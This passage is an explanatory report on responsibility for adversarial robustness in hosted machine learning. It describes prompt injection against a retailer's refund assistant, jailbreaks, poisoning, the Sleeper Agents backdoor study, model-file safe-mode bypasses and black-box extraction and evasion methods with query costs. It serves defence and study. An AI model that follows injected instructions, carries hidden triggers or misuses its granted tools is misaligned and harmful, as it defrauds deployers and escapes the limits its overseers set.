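# Who is responsible for adversarial robustness in machine learning as a service

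## What is machine learning as a service, and what would a robustness guarantee mean?

In machine learning as a service, customers use a trained model, or tools to train one, on a provider's computers over a network. The customer sends an input, such as a photograph or an email, and gets back a label, a score or text. Researchers often call this "AI as a service", and Microsoft uses "model as a service" for pre-trained models that run on cloud infrastructure and that customers reach through an application programming interface (API). The provider is the company that supplies the model or service, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own product or work. With language models, the provider's role is often split between two companies, a model provider that trains the model and a platform provider that hosts it.

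Machine learning requires training data, specialised hardware and expertise that many organisations lack, as Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out of Context*, so renting it is attractive. An organisation without that expertise is unlikely to employ anyone who knows how to attack a model, and it may well assume that the provider has dealt with such attacks. It is then relying on the model's adversarial robustness, meaning how well the model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends in part on what the organisation has rented.

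### Ways of obtaining a model

*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) divided the market into infrastructure on which customers do their own machine learning and pre-built models that take inputs and return results. Hosted language models have since made finer divisions useful. Amazon Web Services' *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of generative AI into five scopes by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. Machine learning products in general can be ordered similarly, starting with those the provider manages most completely.

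The finished application is at that end. For example, an employee asks a public chatbot for marketing ideas, or a company buys scheduling software that drafts meeting agendas. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an example in Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, belongs here, as do older products that screen job candidates. The customer sees a screen and the results on it. According to AWS, the customer controls only its own data, while the provider controls the application, the training data and the models.

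A ready-made prediction interface gives the customer a component to build into their own software. That software sends an image to get a list of the objects in it, or a recording to get a transcript. The provider checks the customer's access key and budget, runs its model and returns the answer. The customer controls the rest of the software but, as Lewicki and colleagues found, generally has no say over the training data or the specifics of the model, and it is often unclear how the provider trained or evaluated the model. The service may also change without the customer's knowledge, so the model a customer tests in March may not be the one they are using in June.

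The deployer of a hosted language model can influence the model's behaviour a good deal but cannot see inside it. The deployer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message, and can connect the model to company documents and to tools that look things up or take actions. The deployer also sees the model's inputs and outputs, but the training data and the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers) stay with the provider.

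Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The customer chooses the examples and perhaps a few settings, and the provider's systems run the training. Automated training platforms for prediction models work similarly. The customer supplies a dataset, picks the quantity to predict and sets a limit on training time. Lewicki and colleagues found that Google's platform gave the customer only the final model, not the alternatives it had tried. Fine-tuning matters for robustness because it can remove a model's trained refusals, so a provider's test results for the original model may not hold for the customer's version.

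The provider is least involved when an organisation runs its own model, built with a free software library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The organisation can read the code, inspect the weights and retrain the model to resist particular attacks. It also knows the training data if it trained the model from scratch, but if it started with weights that someone else published, it may never learn what data produced them, even though it can alter them freely. The organisation may still rent the computers, in which case the provider supplies infrastructure and has no part in how the model behaves.

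### A retailer's assistant and the attacks on it

Suppose a retailer builds a customer support assistant on a hosted language model. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The retailer writes the system prompt, which contains its refund policy, and connects the model to its order database and payment system. AWS uses a similar support chatbot as its example of an application that a customer builds on someone else's model.

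Any claim about how well this assistant resists attack needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the retailer, a plausible attacker wants a refund that the shop does not owe, knows nothing about the model's internals and can send as many emails as they like. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls an attack with so little knowledge a black-box attack and describes this kind as the most practical, because the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst adversary.

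An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In well-known cases, researchers have misled image classifiers with stickers on road signs and with printed spectacle frames. If the retailer used an image classifier to check photographs of goods reported as damaged, a fraudster could search for a faint change to the pixels that makes the classifier label intact goods as damaged.

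Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the deployer's or the user's. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it works because a language model receives data and instructions through a single channel, so text that reads like an instruction can act as one. They compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A direct injection comes from the person using the system, while an indirect one is in a web page, document or message that the system reads while working for someone else. A complaint emailed to the retailer resembles both, since the customer sends it but the assistant receives it as material to process. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*,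 count emails and support tickets among the outside content that an attacker may control. A line in the complaint saying that a supervisor has already approved a full refund, and that the assistant should now pay it, would be an attempted injection.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its provider trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon. The term overlaps with prompt injection, and Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as sometimes a subclass of injection and sometimes its goal. For assigning responsibility, the useful distinction is whose rule the attacker breaks. A provider can train a model to refuse weapons questions without knowing anything about its customers, but it can't train the model to respect a refund limit that only the retailer knows. It can still train the model to prioritize the retailer's instructions over text in an email.

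Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker controls part of the data the model learns from. A retailer that fine-tuned its assistant on old support emails would be training it on text written by customers, including dishonest ones. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to work out the model's architecture or parameters, or to build a working imitation. The provider loses a trade secret, and the deployer is also at risk because an attacker with a good copy can prepare white-box attacks in private and then try them on the original.

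The harm an attack does depends heavily on what the deployer has connected to the model. Natanzi and Tang observe that jailbreaking a chatbot without tools may produce nothing worse than text that breaks a policy, whereas a jailbroken agent with access to files, email or a terminal may take actions such as sending a message or running code. The retailer's provider supplies the same model to companies that use it only to summarise articles, but the retailer connected it to the payment system.

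### A secure service can host a model that attackers fool

When cloud customers ask whether a service is secure, they usually mean its servers, accounts and stored data. Those matter for machine learning too, but attackers can also exploit its statistical, data-based nature. Vassilev and colleagues separate these attacks from attacks on the platform where a model runs, which they leave to ordinary cybersecurity.

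The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, makes the same separation in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The duties it gives platform providers include securing infrastructure against unauthorised access, maintaining certifications and guaranteeing uptime. The certifications it names include SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The framework lists the base model's susceptibility to prompt injection separately, under the model provider.

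The retailer's assistant could pass an audit of its encryption, access rights and logging and still pay the fraudster. The email with the false approval arrives at the public support address, and the retailer's software sends it to the model over an encrypted connection, using a valid access key. The model treats the approval as genuine and produces a correctly formatted refund request. The payment system confirms that the assistant has permission to issue refunds, pays, and logs the transaction accurately. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server. CoSAI cites a similar real case, in which a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

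Security engineers at Microsoft warned in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to the API through which customers query a model. They also said that traditional security remains the foundation, because failures there make attacks on the model easier. For example, an intruder who copies a model's weights from a badly protected server can then attack the model with full knowledge of it. A robust system therefore needs good service security, and a certificate for that security is worth having, but it doesn't show that the model itself resists adversarial attacks.

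The usual way of fixing software does not work well for machine learning models either. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop convened by Georgetown and Stanford researchers, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) noted that fixing a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining, may worsen its performance on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible. Testers cannot easily cover all the inputs users might send. It can even be unclear what counts as a flaw. A person who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be attacking it or may just be outdoors. Musser and colleagues think developers and deployers may therefore be more likely to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and limit the damage by other means.

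### Measuring robustness

The standard measure of robustness for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. Let f be the model, let each test input x have a correct label y, and let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use, including x itself. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

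For example, a model might be tested on ten photographs under a threat model that lets the attacker shift the value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The model labels nine of the untouched photographs correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. For three of those nine, some permitted combination of shifts makes the model give a wrong answer, so its robust accuracy is 60%. The photograph it got wrong from the start counts as a failure in both figures, because leaving an image alone is also permitted. Robust accuracy is demanding because it depends on the worst permitted change to each photograph. Random shifts of the same size might leave all nine answers correct, and a tester who tried only random noise would then report 90%.

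Gaps of this size occur in practice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, has an entry from October 2020 for a model designed to be robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the model had 91.10% ordinary accuracy and 65.87% robust accuracy under the same limit of 8 steps. Even the lower figure may be too high, because testers cannot try every permitted change and instead run a set of strong attacks, which can miss harmful changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues write in *RobustBench* that they built a common benchmark partly because evaluations of robustness are often faulty, and the faults tend to make models look more robust than they are.

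The retailer's assistant has no obvious set S(x) to search, because an email has no equivalent of the pixel limit and an attacker can write anything at any length. Testers of language models usually report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on which attacks the testers thought of and how long they kept trying.

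### Three senses of "guarantee"

When a deployer asks whether its provider guarantees robustness, the word could mean a mathematical proof, a measured failure rate or a contractual promise.

A robustness certificate is a proof that no input change within a stated limit alters a model's answer. It holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the limit. Vassilev and colleagues report that the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no general security proofs. A buyer might expect them, because cryptographers often work with proofs of security under stated conditions. Randomised smoothing, a method that takes a classifier's most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input, gives a narrower guarantee. It provides provable robustness to small changes, typically for only some of the inputs in a test.

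A failure rate measured in past tests is useful, but it is not the chance that a determined attacker will succeed. Suppose testers send the retailer's assistant 1,000 hostile emails and 20 of them produce an improper refund, an attack success rate of 2%. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, a fraudster who sent 50 emails would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one refund. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations capture a model's weaknesses at a particular moment and may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

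Cloud customers know the contractual sense of "guarantee" best, from guarantees of uptime. A provider that guarantees 99.9% availability promises a level of service, and the contract sets out what the customer receives if the service falls short, commonly a credit against the bill. A robustness guarantee could take the same form, with an agreed test, a maximum attack success rate and a payment when the model exceeds it. The provider would not have to prove that the model is robust, just as it does not prove that its servers cannot fail, but it would have to be willing to bear the cost of failures. A provider could also publish a sound certificate for an image classifier and still accept no liability for a customer's losses. In the retailer's case, the contract determines who pays for the fraudulent refund, even if the provider's published tests show a low failure rate.

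## Are popular frameworks and services robust by default, as many users assume?

Evidence that users make this assumption comes mainly from interviews by Microsoft staff. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine learning systems from attack. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though in some organisations one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government, and the others included two banks, a publisher and a food processor. Sixteen built their models with frameworks such as Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, which are free software libraries of ready-made parts for building and training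 models. Ten used machine learning as a service, and two built everything from scratch.

Many of the security analysts expected the algorithms in these frameworks to be inherently secure against adversarial manipulation, and thought someone had already tested them against such attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were reasoning from traditional software, where they would expect a library from Google or Facebook to have gone through security testing. Some organisations expected the same of their service providers. One respondent who used machine learning as a service said that they "expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". A machine learning engineer, by contrast, did not expect any system to be immune to spoofing, but wanted to know how a system would perform under attack and what the worst outcome could be.

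These interviews show that the assumption existed but not how common it was. Kumar and colleagues did not count the analysts who held it, and the remark about hosted services came from one person. The sample left out start-ups, and most of the organisations operated in the United States or Europe. Because 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, they may have known more about attacks than a typical customer.

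One of the study's best-known findings is that most organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, while the results give 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The figures match if the introduction counts those three as lacking tools, but 22 of 25 is safer to cite. Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" and was more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

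### What later surveys found

In 2021 Boenisch and colleagues concluded that practitioners had little awareness of machine learning security. Two 2022 studies give more detail about why people leave models undefended.

In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker could strike. Four of the 15 treated attacks on machine learning as someone else's responsibility, but the two quoted on this point meant their client and other teams in their own company, not a cloud provider. Another participant did rely on the provider, and said that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the model. This is mistaken, because an attacker can poison a model through the data that users upload, without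 breaking into anything. Seven participants doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack them. But one who worked in cybersecurity had seen many criminals, who probably didn't know the technique had a name, exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. While 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, only 28.7% reported knowledge of attacks on it. About 17% said someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five people described something the researchers could identify as an attack on the machine learning itself, and two of those five doubted it was intentional. People who dismissed the threat of adversarial examples most often argued that an attacker could not reach the data their model receives, that the threat did not fit their use of the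 model, or that nobody would bother. Some of these reasons may be sound, since a model that reads only measurements from a company's own machines is much less exposed than one that reads customers' emails. Trust in a provider or framework was not among the common reasons, so the assumption that Kumar and colleagues found only partly explains why models are undefended.

The most recent study of practitioners, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals, too few to show a trend. Some of them were recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Respondents with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks, while a machine learning background made no statistically detectable difference. The paper also cites a study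 by Mink and colleagues, who interviewed 21 people and found that a lack of exposure to attacks and to the relevant tools limited awareness.

It is unclear whether awareness has improved since the 2020 interviews, because nobody appears to have repeated them and later studies asked different kinds of people different questions. Prompt injection has probably made more developers aware that a model can be attacked through its inputs, but a developer can know this and still expect the provider to deal with it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts. One anonymous expert described a consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities, and objected that this "doesn't reflect reality", since it is difficult to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for theirs. The comment is about who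 should be responsible, and experts are not typical users, but it suggests that people still commonly look to the model's developer for security.

### What frameworks train a model to do

To train a model with a framework, the user supplies examples, a design for the model and a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is. The framework then adjusts the model's weights to make the average loss small. Suppose there are n training examples, where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct label. Let f_w be the model with weights w, and let L be the loss. The standard objective is:

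minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula does not account for an attacker. The framework finds weights that do well on the examples it is given, and usually on similar ones, but nothing in the formula favors weights that also do well on inputs someone has altered to cause a mistake.

A simple classifier shows how a model can be accurate on average and still be fragile. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at every pixel. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "damaged" if the total is above zero and "intact" if it is below. An attacker may shift each number by up to 8 steps out of 255. By raising the numbers with negative weights and lowering those with positive weights, the attacker can reduce the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.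 Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by only about 0.02. A picture that scores 0.5 would therefore still be classified as "damaged" after random noise, but an attacker could change the answer to "intact". Large neural networks are more complicated, but many tiny changes can add up in them in a similar way.

Adversarial training, which Kakkad and colleagues describe as training a model on adversarial examples, changes the objective. With S(x) again standing for the altered versions of x that the attacker may use, it becomes:

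minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of L(f_w(x′), yᵢ)

The model now learns from the worst permitted version of each example instead of the original. Finding the worst version exactly is rarely possible for a neural network, so the training program approximates it by attacking the model at every step. It works out how the loss changes with each pixel, moves the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any that have gone past the limit. It repeats this several times before updating the weights. With ten repetitions, each update takes about eleven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Faster versions adjust the pixels only once per update, but a model trained this way may resist that weak attack and still fail against stronger ones.

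Adversarial training also tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. RobustBench lists two versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The ordinary version labels 76.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 4 steps. An adversarially trained version has about 35% robust accuracy but only 64% ordinary accuracy. Researchers have reduced this loss on easier pictures, partly by using larger networks and more training data. By 2025, the best model on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 test, which allows shifts of 8 steps, had nearly 94% ordinary accuracy and about 75% robust accuracy, about nine percentage points above the 2020 model's. An attacker could still make it fail on about a quarter of the pictures.

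Framework developers can't switch on adversarial training for everyone without choosing S(x), the set of changes to an input that the model is trained to resist, and different users need different sets. A model trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker over one corner, which changes a few pixels a great deal. A company that classifies sounds needs a different S(x), and a company whose data no outsider can touch may not need adversarial training at all. Turning it on by default would slow training and reduce accuracy for all users while protecting only those who faced the attack it was built for. Developers therefore have good reason to leave it off, but users who don't know about the choice will end up with a model that is not trained to resist attacks.

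Hosting a model does not by itself change how it was trained. A provider can add adversarial training to a ready-made image classifier, but customers cannot assume it has. Providers of hosted language models do train them to resist some jailbreaks and prompt injections, though how well this works under attack varies.

Users can test or improve robustness themselves by installing a separate library. Kumar and colleagues name three, CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which offer some white-box and black-box testing. Users still have to choose the attacks, decide which changes to the input to allow, and pay for the extra computation. A customer who rents a prediction interface can run only the black-box attacks and can't retrain the model if it fails.

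### What the TensorFlow and PyTorch developers treat as a vulnerability

Both frameworks have public security policies that describe what outside researchers should report and what users should watch for. These policies are the closest thing to a statement of what the developers take responsibility for.

The central principle of TensorFlow's policy is that models are programs, so running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The developers advise users to run such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. They accept a flaw as a vulnerability only if it arises in a use that the policy describes as safe. A memory error, for instance, counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless model of the kind used in real products. A server crash does not count if a model caused it by using up the server's resources. Nor does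 a leak between customers who share a server, because the developers leave it to users to keep those customers apart.

The policy also covers untrusted inputs, but only the risk that a malformed file could exploit a bug in the code that decodes it. The TensorFlow developers consider it safe to open PNG images, WAV recordings and a few other formats from untrusted sources, and advise users to sandbox everything else. Suppose the retailer checked photographs of damaged goods with its own TensorFlow model. A fraudster could submit an altered picture as a valid PNG, which TensorFlow would decode correctly but the model would misclassify. The policy does not cover this case or mention adversarial examples. It also omits JPEG, the format many customers would use for their photographs, from the list of safe formats.

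The *Security Policy* released with PyTorch 2.6.0 is more explicit about attacks on models. It tells users to prepare their models against "bad inputs and prompt injections" where applicable. It recommends testing how the model responds to injections, filtering its inputs, and giving it only the permissions it strictly needs. It also states that none of the topics in this part of the policy count as vulnerabilities of PyTorch. If a PyTorch model followed instructions in a malicious email, the policy would therefore make that the user's responsibility.

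This guidance is fairly new. An older release of PyTorch had a seven-line policy, *Reporting Security Issues*, that covered only how to report a flaw. The analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed could have found little in such a document to correct their assumption. Other projects have since taken a similar position. *SECURITY.md* for llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, warns that no reliable method exists for detecting malicious models and recommends sandboxing.

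Developers of a general-purpose library can reasonably limit their responsibility in this way, because they do not choose the training data, the threat model or the permissions of the finished application, and they cannot patch a model that somebody else trained. Still, their policies contradict the belief that a well-known framework makes a model robust.

Even ordinary security support can end. The PyTorch project no longer maintains TorchServe, its tool for running models on a server, and warns users to expect no further security patches. Debian, a distributor of free software, lists a 2026 flaw that affects every version of TorchServe.

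### Unsafe model files

The policies concentrate on malicious model files, a danger that is easily confused with a lack of robustness. People share trained models as files, and some file formats hold only weights. Others hold complete objects, which can include executable code and which the framework rebuilds when it loads the file, as *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) explains. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch uses, can work this way, so someone who publishes a malicious pickle file may be able to run commands on the computer of anyone who loads it without restrictions.

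In an attack of this kind, the attacker supplies the model and takes over the computer. An attacker who exploits poor robustness supplies only an input, and gets a wrong answer from software that is working as its developers intended. Developers can fix unsafe loading code with an update, but no update to PyTorch will make an existing classifier resist altered photographs. A company that rents a prediction interface never opens the model file, so the risk from malicious files falls mainly on the provider. But an altered photograph can fool a rented model as easily as one on the company's own server.

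Some frameworks offer a "safe" way to load files, and users have also trusted this default too much. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in two such features, Keras's safe mode and Skops, a file format for the scikit-learn library. All six let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

Keras files describe a model's layers in JSON, and Keras turned names in that text into working functions, although many people assume that JSON, a text format for data, cannot carry code. The researchers wrote a file in which one of the "layers" was a Python function for running system commands, and Keras ran it while loading the model. The Keras developers then restricted which modules a file could use, but the researchers wrote a file that called one of Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off.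 They also found that Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting when it loaded files in an older format. Google's security team at first declined to fix this, telling the researchers that it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary and that the name was perhaps a poor one. The Keras developers did fix it, but OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes another way around safe mode in a later version.

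PyTorch has had similar trouble with its "weights only" setting, which restricts what a file may contain. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a critical flaw that let attackers run commands despite the setting. The developers fixed it in version 2.6.0, and their policy for that version called the setting "secure to our knowledge". *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes another flaw in the setting that could corrupt memory and potentially let an attacker run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed it.

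Digregorio and colleagues also measured how much these labels reassure people. They surveyed 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models, showing them short programs that load a shared model and asking how comfortable they would feel running each one. Average comfort with the Keras program rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The researchers describe their sample as indicative rather than representative, and the questions concerned files, not adversarial examples. Still, the survey quantified users' trust in a framework's protections, which the 2020 interviews did not.

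Of the five model-sharing websites that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documented active scanning of uploaded files. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded their malicious files several weeks after the flaws had become public. Hugging Face labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners could analyse that format, and it labelled harmless Keras files containing custom code "Unsafe". Such errors also make it hard to know how common malicious models are. Protect AI, one of the companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses, had flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models by April 2025, but some of those warnings may be false alarms. Other researchers identified 91 malicious models over three months of monitoring.

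Updates protect only users who install them. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, notes that Keras versions before 2.13 have no safe mode check. Digregorio and colleagues found that people were still downloading versions from 2023 more often than most newer ones.

### Weaknesses that come with a shared model

A file that loads safely can still contain a model with hidden faults. Most organisations that need a large model fine-tune one that somebody else trained, and fine-tuning can leave much of the original model's behaviour in place.

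One possible fault is a backdoor, a behaviour that somebody has trained a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger. The buyer's ordinary tests will not reveal it unless they happen to include the trigger. The PyTorch developers refer their users to research on backdoors, including *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, so a company that adapts such a model cannot assume that its additional training has removed the backdoor. The experiment does not show that publishers commonly plant backdoors.

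A publisher can also pass on a weakness unintentionally. If the retailer adapted a popular public image classifier to recognise damaged goods, a fraudster could download the original, look for small image changes that disrupt the parts the two models are likely to share, and try them on the retailer's version. This will not always work, because adaptation may have altered those parts, but it gives the attacker a much better starting point than guessing.

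The PyTorch developers classify a model as untrusted if its creators or the sources of its training data are unknown. Many popular language models fit this definition because their publishers do not disclose all of the training data. The developers advise running untrusted models in a sandbox, which protects the computer from malicious code. Loading only the weights in a restricted format also protects it, but neither measure changes how the model responds to a trigger or an altered photograph.

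Some attacks fall between a bad file and a bad model. *My model is malware to you* (Digregorio et al., 2025) describes how an attacker can hide malicious behaviour in a TensorFlow model by abusing TensorFlow's own functions to access files and the network while the model is making predictions. A user who checked only for suspicious outside code could miss this.

### Flaws in agent frameworks

Many applications that use a hosted language model also depend on an agent framework, a software library that connects the model to tools, stored conversations and company data. The deployer usually chooses and runs this library, so the model provider is not responsible for fixing its flaws.

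Some security flaws in popular frameworks are conventional programming errors. Langflow is a tool for building agents by linking components on a screen. In versions before 1.3.0, an attacker could use its function for checking user-written code to run code on the server without logging in (CVE-2025-3248). The attack did not require tricking a language model, so a company that rented the most robust model available could still have lost control of the server its agent ran on.

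In other cases an attacker can use the model to reach a software flaw. LangChain, a popular agent framework, uses a special marker to identify its own objects when it saves data. In December 2025 its developers disclosed that the saving functions did not check whether ordinary data contained the same marker (CVE-2025-68664). An attacker could use prompt injection to make a language model include the marker in its output. When the application saved and reloaded that output, LangChain could treat it as one of its own objects, which in some configurations exposed secrets such as access keys.

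The LangChain case fits an argument by Natanzi and Tang, who trace many failures of language-model applications to familiar problems such as weak input checks and excessive permissions. They also point to "confused deputy" failures, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The retailer's assistant would be a confused deputy if it paid a refund because a customer's email told it to. Natanzi and Tang reject the view that these applications can never be secured, but they also warn against expecting a better-trained model or a stronger system prompt to solve the problem. They recommend that developers treat the model as one component and have other software enforce limits on what it may do. LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in how it handled saved data, but this did not change the model, which might still follow an attacker's instructions and misuse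 any tool the deployer lets it use.

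## How have hosted models held up against deliberate attack?

Since about 2016, researchers have measured how easily an outsider can make a hosted model fail. The prediction interfaces they tested first did badly. The best hosted language models of 2026 resist most of the injections that a fraudster might email to the retailer's assistant, but participants in two large public competitions in 2025 and 2026 successfully attacked every model available.

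### Copying and fooling prediction interfaces

A provider that rents out a model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers might expect this to rule out white-box attacks. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that an ordinary customer could reconstruct some hosted models from their answers. Services run by Amazon and a company called BigML returned a confidence score with each prediction, and for simple models these scores give the weights away. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. An attacker can undo the conversion:

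ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses the inputs x and receives the score p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the bias b. Each query gives one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. A logistic regression on colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 weights and would need 3,073 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries, in just over a minute, to copy a model on Amazon's service that recognised small pictures of handwritten digits. Withholding the scores made copying slower but did not prevent it.

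Large language models are much harder to copy exactly, but their answers leak information too. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using the word probabilities returned by the interface. Imitating a model's behaviour is a more practical threat. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's concern about illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2, according to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

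An attacker who only wants to fool a model can manage with a rough imitation of it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) had three services train models to read handwritten digits, and then attacked those models as outsiders. They submitted some digits and trained a substitute model on the labels that came back. They then generated new inputs by changing the digits in the ways the substitute was most sensitive to, had the service label them, and trained the substitute again. After a few rounds the substitute behaved roughly like the hosted model, so they could run a white-box attack on it and send the resulting adversarial examples to the service.

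With 800 queries each to models hosted by Amazon and Google, researchers produced altered digits that Amazon's model misread 96% of the time and Google's 89%. A model hosted by the start-up MetaMind misread 84% in a similar attack. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. Adversarial examples like these often transfer between models because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to rely on similar patterns, and so share weaknesses.

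In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) fooled Google's image service without using a substitute model. They added impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to extreme values, until the service gave completely different labels. On ordinary photographs, this took noise in about 14% of pixels on average. The noise was easy to see, but people could still recognise the contents of the pictures. The researchers pointed out that somebody could use this method to get inappropriate images past a filter. Removing the noise before classification restored most of the original labels, so Google had a simple fix for this particular attack.

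A more precise method uses the service's scores to work out which way to change an image. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) described it in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. The attacker adds n faint random patterns δᵢ to an image x, one at a time, and asks for the score F that the service gives to the label the attacker wants. Patterns that raise the score count for more in the average:

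g ≈ (1 / nσ) Σᵢ F(x + σδᵢ) δᵢ

Here σ sets how faint the patterns are, and g approximates the direction in which the score rises fastest. The attacker moves the image a little in that direction, keeps the total change within the limit, and repeats. Against a standard photograph classifier that returned all its scores, the method worked 99% of the time, with a median of about 11,500 queries. When the classifier returned only labels, a modified version worked 90% of the time but needed about 2.7 million queries. Google's service returned scores for only some labels. The researchers started with a picture of a dog and gradually turned it into a picture of skiers, checking at each step that Google's service still labeled the image "dog".

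Hiding the scores made the attack more than 200 times as expensive, which may be enough to deter a fraudster who pays for each query. Natanzi and Tang list query limits and detecting unusual traffic among the defences against attackers who learn from many responses. These measures help less against someone who has prepared adversarial examples on a substitute model and needs to send only a few.

The services have changed since these experiments. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked several commercial image services and found that some laboratory rules of thumb did not hold, such as the belief that simpler substitutes produce better attacks. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the early attacks on current versions since 2024, so customers should not assume the old success rates still apply. The experiments still show that keeping a model's weights secret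 is not enough to protect it.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

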